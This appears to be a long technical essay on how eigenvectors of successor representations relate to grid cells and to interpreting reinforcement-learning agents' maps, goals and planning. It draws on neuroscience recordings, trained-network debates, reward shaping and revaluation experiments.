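Researchers measure hexagonal regularity with a gridness score. They correlate a cell's firing map with shifted copies of itself to produce a map of its spacing, then rotate that map and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after rotating by 60° or 120° but not by 30°, 90° or 150°. The score is the correlation at the first two angles minus the correlation at the other three. Some versions use the average of each group, and others use the extremes. A square lattice matches itself at 90°, which lowers its score.

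De Cothi and Barry found a mean gridness of −0.27 for standard SR eigenvectors and −0.28 for those from boundary cells. The standard eigenvectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.60, so some look like grids. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, about 14 of the 160 boundary-based eigenvectors counted as grid cells in the square. Their mean gridness was only 0.37, compared with 0.89 for Carpenter and colleagues' cells in an ordinary box. Both averages include only eigenvectors or cells selected for gridness, so selection alone can't explain the gap.

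Using boundary cells brought two other features close to the recordings. Real grid fields are less elongated than those of the standard eigenvectors, and their peak firing rates vary more from field to field. The pattern didn't become any more hexagonal, which suggests that the crude division of the room into squares isn't the problem.

Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a related mismatch. In a rectangular room, an eigenvector can have different spacings along the length and width, while a real grid's spacing is about the same in all directions unless the environment changes.

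Dorrell and Whittington consider the modules a more serious problem. In the eigenvector model, each module has only two cells, whereas a real module has about a thousand, which together cover every shift of the pattern. The walls explain part of this shortage because they fix each pattern in place. A cosine in a corridor has to be flat where it meets a wall, so a copy shifted by a quarter of a wavelength is not an eigenvector.

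Their other objection is that the eigenvectors are too sensitive to behaviour. Grid-like patterns appear only if the simulated animal wanders at random, but real grids stay hexagonal under a wider range of behaviour. Dependence on the policy was one of the SR's attractions as an account of place cells, but it is a weakness in an account of grid cells.

### Cells that keep their relations when the grid bends

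Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked at whole modules instead of single cells. When a rat walks one grid spacing along an axis of the grid, every cell in the module ends up firing as it was at the start, and the same happens along a second axis. A surface that loops back on itself in two independent directions like this is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If a module works as a unit, its joint activity should therefore trace out a torus.

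The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in three rats and identified six modules. They tested for a torus with a method that counts holes in a cloud of data points, rather than relying on a picture. A torus is one connected piece with two loops and one enclosed cavity, and the activity of all six modules had this signature while the rats foraged in an open square.

They then put the rats on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel. The individual grids became irregular, but the activity of each module still formed a torus, and each cell kept roughly the same position on it. The average correlation between a cell's maps on the torus in the two environments was 0.79, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during dreaming (REM) sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module without one in either state had only 72 cells, which may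 have been too few to detect one.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that grid cells encode the eigenvectors of the current environment. A wheel-shaped track has different links from an open square, and so different eigenvectors. The hypothesis does not require two cells whose firing patterns were shifted copies of each other in the square to keep that relation on the wheel. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the connections between the cells produce the torus, as in a continuous attractor network, whose wiring allows only a limited set of joint activity patterns.

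A defender could reply that the brain learned the eigenvectors of open space early in life and kept them, which might explain the torus. But then the results from trapezoids and hairpin mazes would no longer support the hypothesis, because they suggested that the eigenvectors change with the environment. It seems simpler to suppose that the torus is fixed and that walls distort how the brain maps positions onto it.

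### How non-negative weights produce hexagons

Several modified models produce better grids. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) simulated a network that learns the main component of place-cell activity. When its connections could be positive or negative, the patterns were square-like, with a gridness of 0.30. Gridness rose to 1.07 when the connections could only be positive, as most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are.

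Suppose the network does best by putting as much of its pattern's power as possible into waves of one preferred length. Waves have negative parts, so the network must add a constant to keep the pattern from falling below zero, and that constant uses up some of the pattern's fixed total power. Three waves of height 1, at 60° to one another, add up to peaks of height 3 and troughs of depth 1.5. They therefore need a smaller constant than two such waves at right angles, whose troughs are as deep as their peaks are high.

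| pattern | power in the preferred waves, with a constant only | with weaker waves added |
|---|---|---|
| one set of stripes | 33% | at most 50% |
| two sets at 90° | 20% | at most 50% |
| three sets at 60° | 40% | 51% |

The last column comes from Dordek and colleagues' analysis, in which the network can also use weaker waves to fill in the troughs. The hexagonal pattern is still the best, but by a small margin.

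The repair depends on having a preferred wavelength. Ordinary place fields, shaped like a Gaussian bump, favour the longest waves, and so does the SR, since its largest eigenvalues belong to its smoothest eigenvectors. Dordek and colleagues got no hexagons with plain Gaussian inputs, but they did after subtracting a broader Gaussian from each bump, which surrounds the place field with a ring of negative values. Dorrell and Whittington object that place cells don't have such rings, though Dordek and colleagues also got hexagons by instead using the change in place-cell activity over time, or output cells that adapt to their own recent activity.

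Eigenvector models do not fully reproduce grid-cell modules. Dordek and colleagues' model produces at most two grid spacings, though their ratio of about 1.4 matches the recordings. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the grids in such models also fall into two groups rotated 30° from each other, whereas the cells in a real module share one orientation.

### One set of waves for every direction

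The eigenvectors of a random walk describe how an animal's position spreads out, but animals also need to predict where they will end up if they go north. *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (Yu, Behrens and Burgess, 2020) showed that the same set of eigenvectors can be used to predict movement in every direction if each action has the same effect everywhere. For example, in the one-way loop of four rooms, the pattern 1, i, −1, −i is still an eigenvector when the direction of travel is reversed, but its eigenvalue changes from i to −i.

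In two dimensions the shared eigenvectors are plane waves. If k gives a wave's direction and frequency, and the animal moves by v, the eigenvalue is

e^(ik·v) D(k),

where D(k) is the eigenvalue for random spreading alone. The first factor shifts the wave by the distance moved, and the second weakens it as the position becomes less certain. Multiplying by a new eigenvalue at every step therefore performs path integration. In Yu and colleagues' simulations it worked perfectly for up to 1,000 steps when the movement noise was low.

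The method assumes a world without edges, where leaving on one side means coming back on the other. To handle a room with walls, Yu and colleagues embed it in a space at least twice as long and wide, and they correct the predictions separately for obstacles. Because the waves don't depend on the walls, the model no longer explains the distortions in trapezoids and hairpins without an extra mechanism. Yu and colleagues also impose the hexagonal pattern by selecting six waves of equal length at 60° steps.

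The resulting grids are described as eigenvectors because they are sums of eigenvectors. This is correct for random spreading, where waves of equal length share an eigenvalue, but not for a step north, which shifts each wave by a different fraction of its cycle. The six waves together still span an invariant subspace, which is enough for prediction.

### A decorrelated version of the SR

In *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025) took the logarithm of each entry of the SR matrix, subtracted the logarithm of how often the animal visits the destination, and set negative results to zero. They then approximated the resulting matrix with 100 non-negative features per position and discouraged correlations between the features.

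In a square room of 900 positions, 27.6% of the resulting units counted as grid cells. The features also supported path integration, giving the correct path for about 97% of sequences of ten random moves. When the researchers required sparse features instead of decorrelated ones, the same matrix produced units resembling place cells.

These features are no longer eigenvectors of the SR. Fewer grid cells appeared when the discount factor was 0.98 or below, whereas the SR's eigenvectors don't depend on the discount factor. The study shows that predictive information can lead to grid-like units, but whether it does depends on the constraint.

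### Grids for keeping track of movement

Dorrell and Whittington think the shifted copies in a module are there for path integration. Within one module, the currently active cell and a step north together determine which cell should be active next, wherever the animal is in the room. A code with randomly scattered firing fields could distinguish more positions with the same number of cells, but the brain would have to learn the effect of a step north separately at each position.

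They optimised a small population of simulated neurons with non-negative activity under four sets of conditions:

| how well the code must separate positions | without path integration | with path integration |
|---|---|---|
| measured linearly | place cells with one field | one module of grid cells |
| measured nonlinearly | place cells with many scattered fields | several modules of grid cells |

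The linear measure keeps increasing as a code further separates positions that are already far apart in its activity, while the nonlinear one stops increasing once they are easy to tell apart. When there were more neurons than positions, ordinary place cells were best in every case. So grid cells seem to be a good solution when neurons are scarce and the code must be easy to update.

Experiments also support this account. Removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact, and made the animals worse at path integration. In attractor models, conjunctive cells receive input from a grid cell and pass it on to a neighbour shifted in the direction of movement. Estimates of the connections in real brains fit this. But the models that derive grids from an objective don't yet explain the conjunctive cells, so none of them covers all four findings.

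Path integration is compatible with an eigenvector account of grid cells. The waves in Yu and colleagues' model are eigenvectors of movement, which is the same in every open space, whereas Stachenfeld and colleagues' eigenvectors depend on the animal's policy and the walls. If grid cells reflect the dynamics at all, the evidence from modules and the torus favours the eigenvectors of movement. For an artificial agent, this is another reason to compare activations with the effects of individual actions as well as with the policy-averaged matrix P.

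### The dispute over trained networks

Grid-like units also appear in some artificial networks trained on path integration, and researchers disagree about what this means. In a typical experiment, a recurrent network receives a series of movements and is trained to output its position, often by reproducing the activity of simulated place cells. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offers a mathematical explanation that connects these networks with hand-built attractor models.

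Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the idea that path integration naturally produces grids in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. The networks they trained almost always learned the task but almost never developed grids. Those that did depended on carefully chosen output targets, which might not be biologically plausible, and their grid-like units lacked key properties of real grid cells. Fiete adds in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that relaxing any of these output requirements makes a network much less able to form grids, though it usually still solves the task.

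Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, set out the other side's theory, in which grids form only with non-negative firing rates and output targets that have a positive centre and a negative surround. They also report that trained networks fit neural recordings better than hand-designed models do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, restate the objection that researchers inserted the grids by means unrelated to path integration.

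Both sides find that the targets matter a great deal, but they disagree over whether those targets are a discovery about the brain or a way of building grids into the networks. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for particular settings is fatal, because the brain might use those settings, but they see the lack of evidence for negative surrounds as a real threat. Later networks, including some from Schaeffer and colleagues, have produced aligned grids with other objectives, which weakens the claim that grids need this one kind of target. Those objectives still contain several ingredients besides path integration, so it seems that path integration helps to produce grids but isn't enough by itself.

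### Judging a grid-like unit in an agent

A hexagonal unit in a reinforcement-learning agent may not mean that the agent has learned the eigenvectors of its environment's dynamics. Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a large reinforcement-learning agent, but Dorrell and Whittington mention concerns that smoothed random noise is just as grid-like. The right control is therefore a set of random patterns as smooth as the agent's units.

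Choosing the best-looking examples makes the problem worse. Suppose a layer has 500 units, each a random mixture of the ten smoothest non-constant eigenvectors. A typical unit has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the eigenvector it matches best, and there is about an even chance that at least one unit exceeds 0.9. That unit would look convincing in a figure, even though the layer has no tendency to assign eigenvectors to units. Researchers should report how many units pass a threshold fixed in advance, and in how many separately trained networks.

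Looking at single units can also miss a real match, as in the square room with repeated eigenvalues. A perfect hexagonal grid has a correlation of only 0.58 with each of its three component waves, even though it lies entirely within the subspace they span.

Even when a network develops real grid units, it may not rely on them to track its position. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies by Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues of networks that had learned to path-integrate and had developed hexagonal units. The networks could still track their position without those units. Units that fired in parallel bands seemed to do the calculation, and the training targets had produced the hexagonal patterns from them.

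## What the eigenvectors show and hide about an agent's goals

A researcher who has shown that an agent's activations match the eigenvectors of its environment's dynamics, and that the agent uses them, knows a good deal about the agent's map of the environment but not its goal. "Goal" could mean the reward that trained the agent, the policy it learned, or the places where it ends up, and these can differ. The Crafter agent, for example, usually ended its episodes in lava, which earned it no reward.

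### A reward as weights on the eigenvectors

Take a fixed reference policy whose transition matrix P has a full set of eigenvectors φ₁, φ₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Any reward over the states is then a weighted sum of them, r = Σ wᵢφᵢ. The SR multiplies each φᵢ by 1/(1 − γλᵢ), so the values of the reference policy are

V = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ / (1 − γλᵢ).

The dynamics supply the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues, and the reward supplies only the weights wᵢ. For the random walker in the four-room corridor, with γ = 0.9, they are:

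| pattern | weight if room 4 pays 1 | weight if room 1 pays 1 | multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 |
| end to end | −0.46 | 0.46 | 2.75 |
| ends against middle | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| alternating | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

Moving the reward to the other end changes the sign of two weights. Replacing the reward in room 4 with a penalty of the same size changes the sign of all four weights. An agent that seeks room 4 and an agent that avoids it can therefore have the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

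The options that Machado and colleagues build from eigenvectors have the same ambiguity. In a four-room gridworld, the second eigenvector of the SR contrasts two diagonally opposite corners and yields one option for each corner.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues built an agent that keeps information about the environment's dynamics separate from information about rewards. One version computes its features in advance from a uniform random walk, then learns only the weights by regressing the rewards it receives on those features. They tested it in a maze with 84 free cells, where the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps. The agent's return dipped briefly at each switch and otherwise stayed near the maximum, while a DQN agent lost most of its return each time. The comparison favours their agent because it starts with a complete description of the maze. Its features were identical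 before and after each switch, so examining them alone would not reveal which goal was active.

The exception is when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the goal then changes the dynamics. Suppose the random walker's episode ends when it reaches room 4. The bottom row of P is then all zeros, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is no longer constant but 1, 0.80, 0.45, 0. The eigenvector would be the same if room 4 contained lava that ended the episode. It shows where episodes end, but the researcher still has to find out whether reaching that place is the agent's goal.

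### When the agent's own policy supplies the eigenvectors

A trained agent doesn't wander at random, so its transition matrix might contain traces of its goal. Suppose the corridor walker steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and stays put when it bumps into an end. Its second-largest eigenvalue is 0.424, lower than the random walker's 0.707, because the walker soon ends up near room 4 wherever it starts. The eigenvalues depend on how strongly the walker drifts but not on the direction, so a walker that steps left with probability 0.9 has the same eigenvalues.

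To see where the agent ends up, a researcher needs a different kind of eigenvector. A right eigenvector v satisfies Pv = λv and assigns a number to each state a walker might start from. A left eigenvector u satisfies uP = λu and describes how a crowd of walkers spreads over the states. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) explains that the two kinds have the same eigenvalues but generally differ if the matrix is not symmetric. The random walker's matrix is symmetric, so the distinction doesn't matter there. For the walker that prefers to go right, it does:

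| eigenvector | room 1 | room 2 | room 3 | room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, eigenvalue 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left, eigenvalue 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.9% | 88.9% |
| right, eigenvalue 0.424 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| left, eigenvalue 0.424 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 | −1 |

The left eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is the stationary distribution π, the long-run share of time the walker spends in each room. This share is nine times larger in each room than in the one before it, so the walker spends 89% of its time in room 4. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes the remaining left eigenvectors as deviations from this distribution that shrink over time. The one in the table represents a surplus of walkers in the first three rooms and a matching shortage in room 4.

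The right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is constant for any policy, as long as episodes don't end, and researchers routinely discard it. In doing so, they can also lose the corresponding left eigenvector, which is informative. If a network's activations were exact copies of the rows of M for this walker, with γ = 0.9, its average activation over time would be π/(1 − γ), or 0.01, 0.11, 0.99 and 8.89. Researchers usually subtract that average before comparing activations with eigenvectors, which removes the plainest evidence of where the agent spends its time. Looking at the average first takes little effort, although reading it this way requires knowing which unit stands for which state.

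The second right eigenvector also reveals something about where the walker goes, because it changes a lot between the rooms that the walker seldom visits and hardly at all between rooms 3 and 4. Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, found this flattening in longer corridors. With 200 states, a walker that steps right with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5 has slow features that are flat at the left end and very large at the right end. The small bias compounds along the corridor, so the leftmost state gets about 8 million times as many visits as the rightmost.

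The cause is mostly scale. Slow features must have variance 1 over the agent's experience, so in a state where the agent spends a long-run share π of its time, a feature's value can be at most 1/√π in size. In the four-room corridor, that allows values up to 28.6 in room 1 but only 1.06 in room 4. The actual values are 17.9 and −0.22.

Schüler and colleagues suggest multiplying each feature by √π to correct this. The second eigenvector becomes 0.92, 1, 0.49, −0.31 (rescaled so that the largest entry is 1), which is more even but still unlike the random walker's. The correction is useful to engineers because a value function usually peaks at the goal, where the uncorrected features are flattest. In simulations that fitted the optimal value function with the slowest few features, features from goal-directed behaviour did worse than features from random behaviour, and the correction helped.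 But the uncorrected features are more useful to a researcher looking for signs of a goal, because their flat region shows where the agent spends its time.

### Which way round the ring

The eigenvectors and the time spent in each state can also fail to reveal an agent's policy. For example, suppose six states form a ring and are numbered clockwise. The vector whose entry in state j is e^(2πij/6), where i = √−1, is an eigenvector for any walker that has the same chance of stepping clockwise in every state.

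| walker | eigenvalue of the wave | share of time in each state | eigenvalue after symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise with probability 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.69i | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| random | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| anticlockwise with probability 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.69i | 1/6 | 0.5 |

Only the eigenvalue contains information about direction, as in the grid-cell model of Yu and colleagues. For the clockwise traveller, each step multiplies the wave's strength by 0.85 and turns the wave through 54°. For the random walker, each step halves the wave without turning it. After ten steps, the traveller's wave has about 21% of its strength left and the random walker's has 0.1%.

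Even a complete list of eigenvalues wouldn't show which way the traveller goes. For the clockwise traveller, the mirror-image wave has the eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.69i, so both travellers have the same eigenvalues and differ only in which eigenvalue belongs to which wave. Symmetrisation makes all three walkers identical.

To recover the direction of travel from a network, a researcher could find the plane of activations that matches the wave and its mirror image, then fit the linear map that takes activations in that plane from one step to the next. The researcher can then read the direction of travel by comparing the way the map rotates the plane with the positions of known states. In an agent with an explicit world model, the researcher can fit this map to imagined steps, which would show, before the agent moves, where the model predicts it will go.

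### Why the policy doesn't settle the reward

Knowing the whole policy still isn't enough to identify the reward. The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, usually has many solutions. An agent that always steps right in the corridor could be rewarded only in room 4, or rewarded slightly more in each room than in the one before. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

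A more troublesome ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, which Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, take from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Choose any function Φ of the states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole path, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

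All the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

For example, suppose agent A receives 1 point for every step it begins in room 4, with γ = 0.9. If it always steps right, the values of the rooms are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. A second agent, B, receives A's reward shaped with these values as Φ. B gets nothing for stepping right in any room and loses between 0.73 and 1.71 points for stepping left. Both agents rank all policies in the same order, even though it would be natural to say that A wants to be in room 4 and B dislikes going left.

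A and B would behave differently if someone added a fifth room at the right-hand end. A would stay around room 4. B would walk on to room 5 and stay there, provided that stepping left from room 5 also reduced its reward. People worry about this kind of difference in trained agents, and watching A and B in the original corridor would never reveal it.

Shaping can also make every weight wᵢ zero without changing the best policy. This happens if Φ is the random walker's value function, because the shaped reward then averages zero in every state under the random walk. In that case, all the information about the goal is in the differences between actions. This is a reason to compute eigenvectors over state-action pairs. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues do so for a different purpose, because a set of features that is invariant under the average action needn't be invariant under each action.

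The time an agent spends in a place isn't good evidence that it's rewarded there, either. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse separated from cheese by a narrow corridor with lava walls. The reward is 1 for cheese and −1 for lava. The mouse picks its actions using the values of a random walker, which would probably stumble into the lava before it got through. Those values fall towards the corridor, so the mouse keeps away from it and never reaches the cheese. Its stationary distribution would suggest that it likes the far side of its room, where there is no reward.

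Habit can also lead a researcher who sees only an agent's later behaviour to mistake a former goal for a present one. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) simulated an agent that had spent 1,000 episodes reaching a goal in one of four rooms. When they moved the goal within that room, the habit helped. When they moved it to another room, the agent still tended to enter the old room first and took a longer route than an agent without the habit.

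### Eigenvectors that include rewards

Piray and Daw's model contains a map that combines rewards with dynamics. They wanted to explain how animals replan quickly when a goal moves. The SR is of limited help, because it predicts future visits under the old policy, and a new goal calls for a new one. They therefore give the agent a default policy, such as a random walk, and charge it for departing from it. The charge is κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With this charge, a single linear equation gives the optimal values v*:

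exp(v*/κ) = Z G exp(r_goal/κ).

Here G holds the probabilities of stepping from each ordinary state to each goal state under the default policy. Z is the default representation, or DR:

Z = (diag(exp(−r/κ)) − P)⁻¹,

where r lists the rewards in the ordinary states, which must be negative, and P holds the default policy's transition probabilities between them. The goal's reward appears only outside Z. The map therefore includes the costs along the way but, like the SR, it hides the goal.

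Tse and colleagues explain the difference between the two maps by adding up paths. The SR entry for s and s′ is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from s to s′, each multiplied by γ for every step. The DR entry is a similar sum, but each path's probability is multiplied by exp(r/κ) for every state on the path, where r is the state's reward. With κ = 1.3, the setting they used in their reward-shaping experiments, an ordinary square with a reward of −1 multiplies a path's weight by 0.46. A bad square with a reward of −20 multiplies it by about 0.0000002, so paths through bad squares add almost nothing to the sum.

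If every state has the same reward, exp(r/κ) acts as an ordinary discount factor. The DR is then a multiple of an SR and has the same eigenvectors, so it reveals nothing new unless rewards vary.

When rewards vary, the DR can distinguish a goal from a hazard. Tse and colleagues compute Z over all states, including those where episodes end. In the corridor where room 4 ends the episode, let each of the other rooms have a reward of −1, with κ = 1.3.

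| room 4 contains | top eigenvector of the SR | top eigenvector of the DR |
|---|---|---|
| a goal (reward 0) | 1, 0.80, 0.45, 0 | 0.29, 0.38, 0.60, 1 |
| lava (reward −20) | 1, 0.80, 0.45, 0 | 1, 0.80, 0.45, 0 |

The DR's eigenvector peaks at the goal and falls to zero at the lava. But a low entry doesn't always mean a bad state. Room 1 has the lowest entry in the first row only because it's farthest from the goal.

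Tse and Machado (2026), in *DROGO*, give a general reason for this behaviour. When P is symmetric, the DR's top eigenvector is the pattern u of fixed overall size that minimises

½ Σ P(s, s′)(u(s) − u(s′))² + Σ exp(−r(s)/κ) u(s)².

The first sum, taken over all pairs of states, is the Laplacian's measure of roughness. The second penalises large entries in states with low rewards. The result is a smooth pattern pushed towards zero where rewards are low.

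They trained neural networks to learn the logarithm of this eigenvector directly from transitions. In four gridworlds, the networks' output had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the true values, even when the input was an image. They then gave other agents extra reward for moving to states where the learned values were higher. In a gridworld of four rooms where the shortest route crossed bad squares, agents guided by a DR eigenvector that a network had learned from coordinates needed about 160 steps of training to reach the best return, compared with 1,370 for agents guided by the SR's eigenvector and 14,390 for agents without guidance. The DR-guided agents stepped on bad squares about 7 times while learning, compared with 130 times for the SR-guided agents. In two of the four gridworlds, however, the DR reduced training time but not visits to bad squares.

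These results show that reward-aware eigenvectors are useful when engineers supply them, but not that ordinary training produces them. Computing the DR also requires knowing the reward, which is what an interpretability researcher is trying to find. The researcher could compute the DR for several candidate rewards and see which version best fits the activations. This could reveal which regions the agent treats as low-reward, but it can't distinguish between two candidate rewards that are each constant over all states.

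Recordings from grid cells give some support for a map that doesn't depend on current behaviour. Derdikman and colleagues recorded rats in a hairpin maze and then trained rats to run the same zigzag route in an open box. The grid patterns changed in the maze but not when rats ran the route without walls. Eigenvectors of the SR should have changed in both cases, because the policy changed in both. Piray and Daw argue that eigenvectors of the DR fit better, because the default policy can stay the same. Their account partly answers the objection that eigenvector models of grid cells are too sensitive to behaviour. If they are right, even a perfect reading of a rat's grid cells would show little about where the rat was trying to go.

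### Measurements that could expose a goal

If an agent estimates values, a researcher can use them to recover a reward. The Bellman equation gives r = V − γPV. In terms of eigenvectors, each reward weight wᵢ is the value function's weight on φᵢ multiplied by 1 − γλᵢ. The result depends heavily on P. For agent A's values, the formula returns the true rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 when P is A's own transition matrix. With the random walker's matrix, it returns 0.36, 0.77, 0.86 and 1.45, as if every room had a reward. A uniform random walk is therefore the wrong reference for recovering a reward from a critic that estimates the values of the agent's own policy, though it may be a good one for studying the agent's map.

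How well this works depends on how the agent was trained. In the maze experiment by Halvagal and colleagues, DQN learned a more accurate value function than PPO's critic. That critic shared its features with the policy, and the researchers think the policy's training signal dominated. The activations of such an agent may show what it will do much more clearly than what it was rewarded for.

World models that predict reward can show an agent's goals more directly. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) averages a model's predicted probability of reward at each place the agent visited in the last 50 bouts of exploration. An algorithm then spreads value backwards from this map of expected reward, along the transitions the agent made. That agent's policy is to move to the neighbouring place with the highest value, so the map describes what drives it.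 But in an agent like Dreamer, the policy is a separate network, which might have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. The reward map also doesn't cover places the agent has never been.

To find out what the agent pursues, the researcher has to change the situation so that the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. The fifth room does this for agents A and B. For the mouse, the researcher could replace the lava with ordinary floor and let the agent update its values. If it then goes for the cheese, the lava was keeping it in its room. For a suspected habit, the researcher could raise the reward at the new goal, since in Piray and Daw's model a large enough reward overrides a habit. If the agent then stops visiting the old room, that room was probably not a goal in its own right.

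## What the eigenvectors show and hide about planning

Two agents with the same map and the same goal can choose actions in different ways. One may plan, which means using a model to evaluate courses of action it has not yet taken, such as the routes leading from a junction. The other may rely on cached prediction, where it builds a long-run forecast from past experience, stores it, and looks it up when it has to choose.

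The SR is a cached prediction that adds up all future visits in advance, whereas the transition matrix P describes a single step, so the adding up must be done later. P and the SR have the same eigenvectors, so even a perfect match between those eigenvectors and a network's activity can't show which matrix the network stores. The relative strengths of the patterns provide a little more evidence. In the four-room corridor, the end-to-end and alternating patterns are equally strong in P, apart from their sign, while in the SR with γ = 0.9 the end-to-end pattern is 4.5 times as strong as the alternating one. But a network whose patterns have the same relative strengths as the SR's might still be planning, since it could have computed the SR from P a moment earlier.

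### New rewards and new links

Behaviour distinguishes the two better, because a cached forecast goes out of date when the environment changes. Suppose rooms 1 to 7 form a ring in that order, with a reward of 1 in room 1. An agent has explored at random and stored the SR with γ = 0.9. From room 4 it can reach the reward in three steps through rooms 3 and 2, or in four through rooms 5, 6 and 7. It compares the stored values of rooms 3 and 5 and goes to room 3.

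If the reward moves to room 6, a change called reward revaluation, the agent only has to update its list of rewards. Multiplying the old SR by the new list gives 0.96 for room 3 and 1.64 for room 5, so the agent turns the correct way on its first attempt.

In transition revaluation, the reward stays in room 1, but someone locks the door between rooms 1 and 2. The agent learns this by trying the door from room 2.

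| values | room 2 | room 3 | room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stored before the change | 1.64 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| after the agent has learned about the lock in room 2 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| correct for a random walker | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

The agent has corrected its forecast for room 2 but not for room 3, because it hasn't walked from room 3 to the lock since the change. Back in room 4, it still heads for room 3. An agent that stored single steps could recombine them and find that the route was closed.

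Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both kinds of test in grid mazes based on Tolman's experiments with rats (*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, 2017). They added a third test, policy revaluation, in which a larger reward appears away from the agent's usual routes.

| what the agent stores | reward appears | passage closes | larger reward off the usual route |
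|---|---|---|---|
| values, with one step of look-ahead | fails | fails | fails |
| the SR, learned from experience | passes | fails | fails |
| P for its usual policy, used to compute the SR at each choice | passes | passes | fails |
| an SR over state-action pairs, revised by replaying memories | passes | passes | passes |

The agent that recomputes the SR fails the third test because it assumes its policy will stay the same. If that policy never takes it towards the corner with the larger reward, it predicts no visits there. The replaying agent avoids this problem by working out, for each remembered step, which next action would now be best. Russek and colleagues gave it 10,000 of these updates between learning of the new reward and being tested. With too few updates, it passed only the first test. None of the failures depended on the choice of parameters.

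The replaying agent makes it harder to use these tests to detect planning, because when it acts it only looks up numbers it computed earlier. Dreamer similarly trains its policy on imagined futures, whereas MuZero searches when it chooses an action. To find out whether an agent plans as it acts, a researcher should therefore freeze its weights and test it immediately after it discovers the change.

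### People adapt to new rewards more easily than to new links

Psychologists have run versions of these tests on people. In one experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. They learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the later pictures, with either the two rewards swapped or the links to the final pictures swapped. Either change should reverse a participant's preference between the starting pictures.

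Participants' preferences shifted more when the rewards had changed than when the links had changed (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). When the links had changed, participants took longer to answer, but their preferences still shifted much more than in games where nothing had changed. A pure planner should handle both changes equally well, and an agent with only a cached successor representation shouldn't react to changed links at all. A mixture of the two fitted the results.

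A second experiment, in which participants chose routes through the rooms of a castle, used policy revaluation to test whether people are slower to learn about links than about rewards. Participants only had to learn about a new reward, but it changed which way they should turn at an intermediate room. They switched their first choice less often than in ordinary reward revaluation, and about as often as when the links had changed. This favours a cached forecast over slow learning of links as the explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) repeated the three tests with 130 low-risk drinkers and simulated rival explanations, including a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

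### An agent that looks like a planner

An agent built on eigenvectors can adapt to new goals so well that it appears to plan. One example is the agent that Côté-Gauthier and colleagues built, which only has to relearn its reward weights wᵢ when the goal moves. It computes its eigenvectors φᵢ over state-action pairs, so the expansion that gives the value of a state also gives the value of an action:

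Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γλᵢ).

The agent picks the action with the highest value, but these values assume that it will follow the reference policy, such as a random walk, after that action. Its choices are therefore only one step of policy improvement over the reference policy. When the only reward is a positive one at a goal, this is enough to reach the goal if moves are deterministic, the values are exact, and the reference policy could get there. A state's value is an average over its actions, so the best action is worth at least as much as the state. Unless that action reaches the goal immediately, it must lead to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as high. Values can't keep growing by that factor forever, so the agent eventually reaches the goal.

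In their 12 × 12 maze, acting on the random walker's exact values gives a shortest path to either goal from every cell, which is more than this argument implies. An observer would see the agent take the best route and adapt quickly when the goal moves, although it never compares routes.

SimpleSF, which learns successor features from images, and DQN both lost most of their return each time the goal changed. Both had to learn from images of the maze during training. One version of the eigenvector agent also received images, but its image-processing network had already been trained to output the correct eigenvectors for pictures of every cell. The other version built its graph from its own experience, but was given the number of the cell it was in. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a bound on the benefit rather than a head-to-head result.

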